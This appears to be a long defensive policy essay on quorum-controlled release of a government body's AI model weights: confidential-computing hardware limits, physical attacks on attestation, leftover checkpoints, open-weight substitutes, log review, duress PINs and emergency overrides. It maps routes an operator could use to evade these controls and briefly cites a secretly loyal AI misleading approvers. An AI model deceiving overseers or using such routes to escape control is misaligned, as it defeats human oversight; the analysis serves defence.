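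A standby server that already holds the model would avoid most of this wait, but it would need its own approval and lease, and eight more GPUs. It would therefore cost far more than the 8.1% of extra capacity needed to offset the worst loss in NVIDIA's test. The body could instead pay approvers to be on call. Which option is cheaper depends on how often the server crashes and how long users can manage without it.

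### What to measure before accepting a system

The body should run its speed tests with a public model of similar size, such as the one NVIDIA used. With the real model, turning confidential mode off for comparison would expose the weights to the operator, and every restart would need the quorum. Asad and Grunseid restarted their server before each run because earlier tests could leave a GPU in a faulty state. One early run without a restart showed a 16% loss for a workload that actually lost 2%.

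1. Compare both modes on the same server, with the body's usual input and answer lengths. Repeat each test at least five times, because differences of one or two percentage points may be noise.

2. Record the time to first token and the time per token, including the slowest 1% of requests. At 50 requests a second, that 1% amounts to 43,200 requests a day.

3. Increase the number of simultaneous requests until throughput stops rising. The expected peak should be well below that point in confidential mode.

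4. Check that the tested image has the same measurement as the one the approvers will authorize. A supplier could otherwise demonstrate a faster program than the one it delivers.

5. Time a complete restart, from switching on the server to the first answer. Do this once during working hours and once at night, with real approvers and a dummy weight key.

6. Install a small patch and record how long the review, approval and restart take. Then introduce a harmless fault and ask the engineers to find it using only the information that the approved image lets out.

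The contract should state the required result for each test, including the longest acceptable restart time. A supplier that promises only "98% of normal performance" could meet that promise on one workload and still deliver a server that is too slow for the body's own workloads.

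## Judging the hardware when the attacker runs the data center

The quorum exists partly to protect the model from the government body that runs the data center. If the head of that body wants to use the model in ways the approvers would refuse, he can't change the HSM's count of approvals, but the body owns the building and employs the guards, and his staff can work on the servers at night for as long as they like. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA promise protection against hostile software on the server, but much less protection against someone who opens the case.

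### What the chip makers promise

AMD (2020) treats the hypervisor, the BIOS, the device drivers and every other virtual machine (VM) as malicious and possibly working together. It trusts only its own chip, including the security processor inside it, and the protected VM. Google's review of Intel TDX describes a similar model, in which the attacker controls the host's operating system, BIOS and hypervisor. Both models therefore cover an administrator who attacks through the host's software.

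| Product | Hostile host software | Memory examined after the server is off | Attacks on the running hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | Covered | Covered for secrecy | Secrecy partly covered, tampering partly or not at all, replay of old data not at all |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Covered | Covered | Out of scope |
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Covered | Not listed separately | "Basic" attacks covered, "sophisticated" ones out of scope |

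The Intel row is based on Intel (2026), a paper on memory protection. Intel's encryption keeps memory secret from someone who sees the encrypted contents once, but not reliably from someone who can keep observing them while the server runs.

In 2020 AMD justified excluding attacks on the memory of a running machine by saying they were very complex and required a lot of local access and resources. An outside thief might lack both, but the data center's owner already has the access.

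NVIDIA promises broader protection than the processor makers it depends on do. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against basic physical attacks, such as taps on the server's memory, as a goal. But the processor protects that memory, and neither Intel nor AMD fully covers such attacks on a running machine. The 400 GB model passes through processor memory on its way to the GPUs, so NVIDIA can't keep this promise alone.

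A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attacker could also compromise the unencrypted traffic between Hopper GPUs, though the necessary equipment may be hard to get because the connection is proprietary. That difficulty might stop a criminal but probably wouldn't stop a government.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, states the underlying assumption that the customer trusts whoever hosts the running machine not to attack the chip. In a cloud, the company hosting the machine usually also runs the hypervisor, so the customer trusts its technicians but not its software. This is reasonable if the company would lose its customers by cheating, but it is a poor assumption about an owner whom the quorum exists to restrain.

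Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly the threat that enclaves should protect against. In a comment on the post, Rob Stubbs replied that the main benefits of enclaves are blocking malicious code on the same machine and proving what is running. He wrote that protecting a whole server from physical attack would need the anti-tamper mechanisms found in HSMs. Stubbs describes the products more accurately, though many buyers expect enclaves to provide the physical protection that Schneier says they should.

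Marketing encourages buyers to expect protection from attackers with physical access. Writing for Intel in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, Valamehr (2026) says that TDX aims to protect workloads even from "malicious insiders", which is true only of insiders who attack through software. RAND's guide repeats a vendor's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The chip makers' own documents contradict this, and buyers should rely on those documents.

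### The October 2025 finding and the replies

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix showed that an attacker with physical access and cheap equipment could undermine the attestation these GPUs rely on, SC Media reported. According to the researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek, NVIDIA's GPU attestation uses confidential VMs as its trust anchor, so a weakness in the processor carries over to the GPU.

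This matters for a quorum because approvers rely on attestation when they decide. The body's head could request an ordinary translation session, without lying about its purpose, and collect three honest signatures. He would then receive the weight key on a machine whose memory he could read, and the HSM and the verifier would both report success.

Intel replied in its *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD said in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because such attacks are out of scope.

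Their positions have changed little since. In its April 2026 paper, Intel still promises only partial secrecy against physical attack. AMD did release fixes for a different physical attack, which could let someone run their own code on its security processor. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the fixes were released from 2 December 2025 as an extra layer of defense, although AMD still considers the attack outside its threat model. So AMD may fix an "out of scope" attack, but it doesn't promise to. AMD also lists a status bit for the fixed versions. The government body should ask whether its verifier can check that bit and reject servers without the fix.

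Firmware probably can't fully fix the October 2025 problem. *TEE Anchor* (2026), published almost a year later, says that a fix requires changes to the memory-encryption hardware inside the processor. A body that buys a server now should assume the server will stay exposed for its whole working life, and should ask suppliers which future processor will include the change.

### What the SL5 draft requires of accelerators

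The SL5 draft sets a higher standard than any of these products meets. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator, such as a GPU, to protect a model even if an attacker compromises the host, intercepts the connections or attacks the hardware itself. Data should enter and leave the accelerator encrypted and be readable only inside it.

To enforce quorum approval when the attacker runs the data center, the accelerator must have its own identity, protected key storage and attestation. It must control its own memory isolation, so that even an administrator of the host can't change the settings. It must encrypt traffic to other accelerators and run only signed code. It also needs tamper protection around its computing cores and memory, wherever data is unencrypted during a calculation.

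Thiergart and colleagues find that NVIDIA's Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code verification depend on the processor's TEE. They also note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

Even if every piece of code is signed, a compromised host might run several approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. According to the draft, current products have no mechanism to prevent this. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design mentioned in the draft, has the accelerator's firmware check the order of operations and doesn't require trusting the host's processor. Another option is to combine the operations into larger programs that reviewers have checked as a whole. This doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it makes the serving software harder to build.

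New hardware features take years to develop, so the draft tells organizations to approach manufacturers while chips are still being designed. It leaves open whether suitable accelerators will exist in time. A government body with one eight-GPU server has little influence over NVIDIA's plans and would probably have to join a larger group of buyers.

The draft also assumes that the organization wants to protect its own model. It requires windowless secure areas, double-door entrances and alarms that guards must answer within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its material, but it lets the organization's own chief security officer certify the site. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification as an open question, but it provides almost no assurance if the organization is the attacker.

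Official US guidance doesn't yet fill the gap. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, covers the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, building, staff and supply chain to a separate initiative.

### Why an HSM resists its owner better than a GPU server

An HSM is much easier to protect than a confidential-computing GPU. It stores a few short keys and performs small calculations, so its maker can put everything sensitive inside one sealed enclosure. Many HSMs erase the keys when their sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure.

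A GPU server holds 400 GB of weights across several GPUs, uses kilowatts of power and needs constant air cooling. Technicians must be able to replace a failed memory module or GPU without destroying the machine. The features that make the server repairable also give an attacker places to tamper with it.

The two devices therefore protect against the same owner for different lengths of time. While the weight key is wrapped, an owner who steals the HSM still has to defeat its tamper protection or persuade three approvers. Once the HSM releases the key to the server, the weights are only as safe as the server, and a better HSM would not make them safer.

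### Everyone the quorum has to trust

Even if the data center is perfectly guarded, the approvers depend on people they will never meet. The table shows what each of these people could undo if a criminal compromised them or a state legally forced them to cooperate.

| Trusted party | What its compromise would undo | What a state might order it to do | What protection would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
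| Processor maker and its signing keys | Proof that the VM is protected | Certify a machine that the state can read | The approvals, if approvers have other grounds for suspicion |
| GPU maker and its signing keys | Proof that the GPUs are genuine and in confidential mode | Certify unprotected GPUs | The approvals and the processor's isolation |
| Firmware signers | Memory isolation, attestation and encrypted traffic | Sign a special version for one customer | The verifier's firmware list, if the hardware still measures firmware honestly |
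| HSM maker | The count of approvers | Sign an update that skips the count | A quorum for installing updates |
| Verifier | The check on hardware and code | Accept one particular machine | The approvers' own checks of the original reports |
| Image builders | The lease, the task list and the ban on exporting weights | Add a hidden function | Source review and matching independent builds |
| Site guards | Physical protection of the running server | Open the door and stay silent | Alarms that reach someone outside |

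The chip makers are the hardest to replace or check. Gu and colleagues found that outsiders can't read much of the code in NVIDIA's system. Google had more help from Intel, but the source code for one TDX component was still unavailable for review. Outside review is still valuable. According to *Intel*, a CRN news report on the review, Google helped Intel find five vulnerabilities. The worst would have let an untrusted operator defeat TDX completely without the approvers' knowledge. Intel has since fixed all five.

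A repair helps only if everyone installs it. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes how Intel adds newly signed components after a flaw is found and asks all relevant parties to deploy them. The government body's verifier must then reject the old components, as it does old enclave images.

If a government legally compels a chip maker to sign a false certificate, there may be no technical trace, because a false certificate signed with a genuine key looks like any other. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so one government may have power over every chip maker in the system. That power would help an American agency trying to escape its own quorum, and it could also let the United States weaken quorum enforcement in other countries that use these chips.

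Reber's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that some policymakers want hardware that could disable GPUs remotely without the user's knowledge, and that NVIDIA's GPUs do not and should not have it. A kill switch would only stop the model, but a backdoor could expose the weights. NVIDIA's refusal is useful evidence of its policy, but a law could override that policy.

### Could cloud staff reach Anthropic's weights?

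A public dispute in 2025 concerned the same kind of attacker. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the security standard its models must meet as they become more capable. Under the standard then in force, Anthropic promised strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams, but excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

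Amazon and Google ran Anthropic's models in their data centers, and Microsoft was about to do so. A critic argued that this probably broke the promise, because if a senior executive at one of those companies approved a theft, the company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers. The critic thought a competent team could then extract the weights, and pointed out that Anthropic's own white paper with Pattern Labs recommended protections that most data centers lacked. The critic estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year.

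Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied the required protections in every environment, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. Another Anthropic employee argued that the policy excluded this attack, because people at a provider with authorized access to the weights counted as sophisticated insiders. This employee doubted that executives would approve a theft, and thought that people who could reach the machines but had no authorized access would probably find it difficult to extract the weights.

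Much of the argument was then about who counted as an "insider". The critic had expected the word to cover perhaps 50 to 100 people at Anthropic, and estimated that including everyone with access to the providers' machines would raise the number to 2,000 or 3,000. The Anthropic employee denied that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access, and offered to push for a clearer definition.

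Another participant defended the cloud companies' engineering. AWS built its Nitro servers so that its staff have no way to log in and read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic answered that unlimited access to the hardware gives an attacker other ways to get at the data.

Nitro is good evidence that one technician could not walk up to a server and copy a model. It is weaker evidence that the controls would stop a company whose executives, engineers and guards cooperate, because that company builds and maintains the controls. Neither side published a test of that case, so the dispute is unresolved.

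The government body has more reason to worry than Anthropic does. A cloud provider that stole a customer's weights would risk criminal charges and losing its business, but a government that takes weights from its own server may face neither. The head of that government may also have influence over the prosecutors.

### Dividing custody of the building and the keys

The body can't make its server as tamper-resistant as an HSM, but it can ensure that no single institution controls both the server and the means to unlock it.

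The HSM should be in the custody of an outside institution, such as a court or the national auditor. Keeping the key service on the body's own premises protects the key from a commercial operator, but not from the body's head. If he is the threat, the key service, the verifier, the spare HSM and all the backups should move too. The approvers can then block the next release even if he seizes the data center.

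Access to the server should require two people from different institutions. The SL5 draft requires two people with its highest clearance to be present in secure areas at all times, and continuous escorts for everyone else. But if the body employs both people, its head can give orders to both. Posting an outside guard around the clock would take 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time staff. A locked rack with two keys, one held by the auditor, is much cheaper. If technicians need two three-hour visits a month, the auditor's representative has to attend for only 72 hours a year.

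A lock can be broken, so the rack also needs tamper detection. Cameras and seals provide evidence of tampering. Alarms should reach the auditor and the approvers directly, because an alarm that alerts only the body's own guards does not protect against the body itself. A lost signal should also count as an alarm.

The rack could also cut the server's power immediately when someone opens the rack. AMD's and Intel's encryption protects memory much better when the server is off than when it is running. The switch must be inside the rack, where the owner can't bypass it from the building's power supply. Cutting the power is less certain to protect the GPUs, because the H100's memory is unencrypted. A false alarm would also stop the model until three approvers agreed to reload it.

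Finally, approvers should refuse to release the key to an unapproved site. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that a normal attestation report doesn't show whether the machine is in a place that prevents physical attacks, so approvers need separate evidence of its location. The paper proposes that the data center's owner certify a security chip in each server. The verifier then matches a signed statement from that chip with the usual attestation. This would expose an operator who secretly moved the model from a reputable cloud to his own basement. It wouldn't help if the data center's owner were the attacker, so the government body should not certify its own site.

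An outside inspector could instead examine each server before it first receives a key, record the identities of its processor and GPUs, and seal the rack. The approval statement would gain a seventh field naming the site and the server. Inspection has to come before key release, because otherwise an owner could tamper with the machine and then wait for a routine approval. A server that has left the inspector's custody, even for a repair, should come off the list until the inspector examines it again.

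A commercial data center would have guards who don't report to the body's head, but an emergency law could still force them to open the door. A site abroad would be harder for the body to seize, but would expose the model to another state's laws. Wherever the server is, the approvers should agree in advance to refuse any release if the inspector's latest report is missing or more than a week old. An approver could then refuse without accusing the body's head of planning a theft.

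## What stays unprotected when the hardware works

Suppose the HSM counts approvals correctly, the enclave runs only the approved image and nobody tampers with the rack. The head of the government body wants a list of political opponents, and the approvers refuse. He could still look for an unsealed copy of the model, use a different model, hide the work inside an approved task, pressure the approvers, query the databases directly or declare an emergency.

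### Copies made before the sealing

Training leaves many readable copies of a model. The training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights, so that it can resume after a crash. If the team saved one a day for 60 days, it would have 24 TB of readable models, and the last few would be almost as capable as the finished one. Engineers may have made more copies for testing, and the backup system may have copied all of them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to inference and warn that insecure backups may defeat it.

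The simpler of the two remedies they describe is to harden the servers that train and encrypt the model, then destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as the encrypted version is ready. To do this, the body needs a list of every place the weights have been. Ordinary deletion often leaves data on the disk, so the body should encrypt its training storage under a separate key from the first day. Destroying that key makes every copy in that storage unreadable, including forgotten ones. Before destroying the key, the body should check that it can restore the model from its sealed backup, or it could lose the model altogether.

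Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "best-effort". It can't reach a copy that an engineer took home during training. The body can search its other storage for files with the same hash as the weights, but this would miss a copy saved at lower precision.

The stronger remedy is to train the model inside a TEE and encrypt it there, so that no readable copy ever exists outside. Every training server must support confidential computing, checkpoints must leave the TEE only in encrypted form, and someone must review the training code for ways to export weights. Training would be slower, by 11% to 24% in the tests on eight Blackwell GPUs described earlier. A body that has already trained its model outside a TEE can't apply this remedy, so it has to rely on destroying the readable copies. If it licensed the model, the developer has copies too, and only a contract or the developer's own quorum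 can control those.

### Using a different model

An official who can't unlock the sealed model can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these models trail the best closed models available to the public. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If the government body's model is as good as today's best closed public models and the gap stays the same, the official could download an equally good one by March 2027. If the body built its model on an open-weight one, the official can download the original now.

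These figures come from a general index, and the gap is wider for some tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, trailed the frontier by four months on narrow cyberattack tasks but by almost seven on long attacks against simulated networks. In one 32-step simulation, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger closed model until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the result for long attacks as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap for the newer GLM-5.3.

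A model that is six months behind can still do serious harm. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

| Task the approvers refuse | Could an open-weight model do it? | What else would limit the official |
|---|---|---|
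| Listing opponents from official records | Probably, because it mostly involves sorting text | Access to the records |
| Turning a published security fix into an attack | Yes, in the Firefox tests | Faster delivery of fixes to users |
| Running a long attack on a defended network | Less reliably | The network's defenses |
| Work that depends on secret training data | Not without the data | Access to the data |

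The quorum's refusal therefore matters most for the last two tasks. The body has the most reason to fear the first task, where the records need more protection than the model.

A large institution can also replace a model that somebody else controls. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model on the US military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow its use for "all lawful purposes" because it wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In a commentary published by Oxford University, Brianna Rosen writes that the Pentagon named the company a supply chain risk on 4 March and planned to stop using its products within six months. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that eight other companies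 had agreements to deploy their AI on classified networks by 1 May. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the move away from Anthropic as almost complete. Later that month, an appeals court upheld the ban on Anthropic in military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

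The refusal came from a supplier instead of a quorum, and the new suppliers may have set limits of their own. But judging from this case, a refusal by whoever controls one model may only delay a determined government by some months. That delay could still be useful because it gives courts, journalists and legislators time to respond.

The best remedy is a rule that covers what AI is used for instead of which model is used. The body's legal mandate could require three approvals before anyone uses any AI system on the population register, and its auditor could check which models and GPU services the body pays for. Such a rule matters more if the body follows Forethought's advice to buy military AI from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers gives some protection against a model with secret loyalties, but each supplier also gives the official another model to try.

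### Misuse during an approved session

Suppose three approvers have unlocked the model to translate documents. An official then submits 1,000 private letters from opposition members for translation. The serving program accepts each request because translation is on the task list, and the approvers never see the letters.

Requiring approval for every use would take too much time, and officials would resist it. Axios reported that during the dispute with Anthropic, administration officials called it unworkable for the military to argue with the company over individual uses, before or afterwards.

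Reviewing a log is more practical. Forethought recommends recording how people use a model and looking for patterns in light of each user's role and duties. A translator in the foreign ministry may have a good reason to submit opposition letters to the model, but a tax clerk probably doesn't.

Random sampling finds sustained misuse but rarely a single bad request. If 1,000 of the day's 4.32 million requests are improper, a reviewer who reads 200 at random has a 4.5% chance of seeing at least one (1 − (1 − 1,000/4,320,000)²⁰⁰). After 30 days of the same misuse and daily sampling, the chance rises to 75%. For one improper request on one day, it is about 0.005%. Sorting the log by account would work better for the opposition letters, because one clerk's 1,000 unusual requests would stand out.

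The operator must not be able to delete or read the log. The serving program can encrypt each entry to an outside auditor's key and include a hash of the previous entry so that the auditor notices a gap. It can also require the auditor's signed receipt for the previous day's log before extending its lease. At 10 KB per entry, the log would take up about 43 GB a day. It would contain every confidential document that officials had submitted, so opening it should also require several people's consent.

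The log can also reveal an attempt to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A cap on each account's requests would slow the copying.

Reviewers will usually find misuse only after the harm has happened, so the log doesn't replace separate approval for the few most dangerous commands.

### What a signature proves about the approver

A valid signature proves that somebody used the approver's key, but not that the approver was free to refuse, understood the request or had the legal authority to agree. Separate signing devices make it less likely that a false display will mislead approvers, but they don't help someone whose job or family is under threat.

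Each signing device could accept a second, "duress" PIN for an approver under sudden threat. The device would appear to work normally, but the HSM would treat the signature as a refusal, report an ordinary technical fault and alert the auditor. An attacker who knew about the feature still couldn't tell which PIN the approver had entered. The HSM maker or the body would have to write and test this function, and it wouldn't help an approver whose employer pressures them for months.

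Secrecy offers some protection against that pressure. Approvers could encrypt their signatures so that only the HSM can read them, and the enclave would check the HSM's signature instead of theirs. If a request then fails, the head of the body learns only that at least three approvers didn't sign. But secrecy would also protect a corrupt approver, so the HSM should send the names to the outside auditor, and a court should be able to see them later.

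The HSM can't distinguish three approvers who collude from three who honestly agree. Requiring written reasons for each approval would give an auditor something to question. Fixed terms and a rule that only a court can remove an approver would make refusal less risky. Forethought suggests that courts might be able to veto unlawful orders to autonomous weapons. The government body could likewise hold each non-urgent request for 24 hours so that a judge could block it. But if a new law made refusal a crime, law-abiding approvers might sign, and no device could prevent that.

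Approvers also shouldn't ask the sealed model to help them judge a request. Forethought warns that a secretly loyal AI system could give misleading advice to its master's opponents, and an approver who relied on such advice would not be deciding independently.

### Systems that accept orders from elsewhere

The body's enclave requires three signatures before the model can search the population register, but any official who can log in to the register with an ordinary password can run the same search without the model or the signatures.

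The register should therefore check the signatures itself. It could refuse any search that returns more than 1,000 records unless three approvers have signed it, whether the search comes from the sealed model, another model or a person. An official could still fetch 100,000 records in 100 searches of 1,000, so the register also needs a daily limit for each account. The register's administrators and backups need the same scrutiny as the model's, because anyone with a copy of the database can search it without these checks.

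A check at the register also reduces the danger from open-weight models, since any other model would face the same limit. So does requiring several approvals for a large payment from a bank account. Neither check can help when the model's answer is itself harmful, such as working code for a cyberattack. In that case, it is only possible to intervene at the model or with its users.

Forethought proposes several controls for autonomous weapons. One is to have different weapons report to different officers, so that a general can command a large force only through human subordinates. Another is a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on a neural network's judgment. Whoever controls that switch could disable a country's defenses, so it needs its own rule about who may use it. An official can bypass all of these controls if the weapons also accept orders from an older control system, so engineers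 have to find and close that route.

### When a refusal stops a system people need

The four-of-five rule for code changes lets two approvers block a security fix. If a third approver is ill, those two can also stop the model altogether. Some safeguards also let one approver order an immediate stop. If hospitals depend on the model to translate for patients, a mistaken or malicious refusal could lead to deaths.

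An emergency override is the obvious solution, but an official who can use it alone can bypass the quorum by declaring an emergency. Forethought expects less scrutiny in a crisis and warns that heads of state might use emergency powers to deploy AI with minimal oversight. Even a genuine emergency can concentrate control. In 2020, ICANN's staff received enough of the officers' keys to open the boxes themselves.

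The body should first try to avoid needing an override. It can keep an open-weight model ready for hospital translations, since being a few months behind matters little for that work. For foreseeable emergencies, three approvers can sign a limited permission in advance that a duty officer activates when the named event happens. A system that can't wait a few minutes, such as ambulance dispatch, shouldn't depend on the quorum.

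If the body still wants an override, the programmable HSM and the enclave can enforce these limits:

1. **Two people start it.** They must come from different institutions. This is weaker than the usual rule, since two compromised approvers are about 20 times as likely as three if each fails independently.

2. **The HSM waits six hours.** During that time, a judge or any three approvers can cancel the request. If one approver could cancel it, the override couldn't end a deadlock that one approver had caused.

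3. **Outsiders know before the release.** The HSM notifies all five approvers, the auditor and the court. It releases the key only after the auditor or the court has returned a signed receipt, so the operator can't hide the request by cutting the connection.

4. **The permission is narrow.** It covers one approved image, a short list of tasks and four hours, with no changes to code or policy. At 50 requests a second, four hours would allow 720,000 requests, so a cap of 10,000 is safer. Only the ordinary quorum can extend the permission, and the HSM allows one override every 30 days.

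5. **The auditor reads everything afterwards.** At a minute each, 10,000 requests would take 167 hours, or about four people working for a week.

A longer delay gives outsiders more time to stop misuse but makes the override less useful in a real emergency. Six hours would be too long after an earthquake and might be too short for a judge to act on a holiday weekend. The body should choose the delay after a rehearsal, and changing it should require the ordinary quorum.

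Frequent overrides can also indicate a problem. A daily vote should fail only about three times a year, so if the body uses the override every month, it probably needs approvers who are easier to reach, or someone is using the override to avoid them.

### A checklist for an inspector

Forethought recommends that AI developers have a team try to defeat all their safeguards in combination, under realistic conditions. An inspector can run a smaller version of that test with a dummy model. The last column of the checklist separates remedies that devices or software can enforce from those that depend on people and law.

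| Question | What to ask for or try | What enforces the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Does a readable copy exist? | The list of storage sites, witnesses' record of the destroyed storage key, and a search for the weights' hash | Procedures, or a TEE if the model was trained in one |
| Can staff use another model for a refused task? | Every AI contract and GPU bill | Law and purchasing rules |
| Would anyone notice misuse during a session? | Submit a harmless but suspicious set of requests and time the response | Enclave software and human reviewers |
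| Can approvers safely refuse? | Private interviews, employment contracts and the record of past refusals | Law and independent institutions |
| Can someone get the same result without the model? | Try a large search with an ordinary login | The database's own software |
| What happens if the approvers block a needed service? | Rehearse with two refusals and one absence | A fallback system and trained staff |
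| Can someone misuse the override? | Start one, cut the connection, and try to shorten the delay or extend the permission | The HSM, the enclave and the outside institutions |
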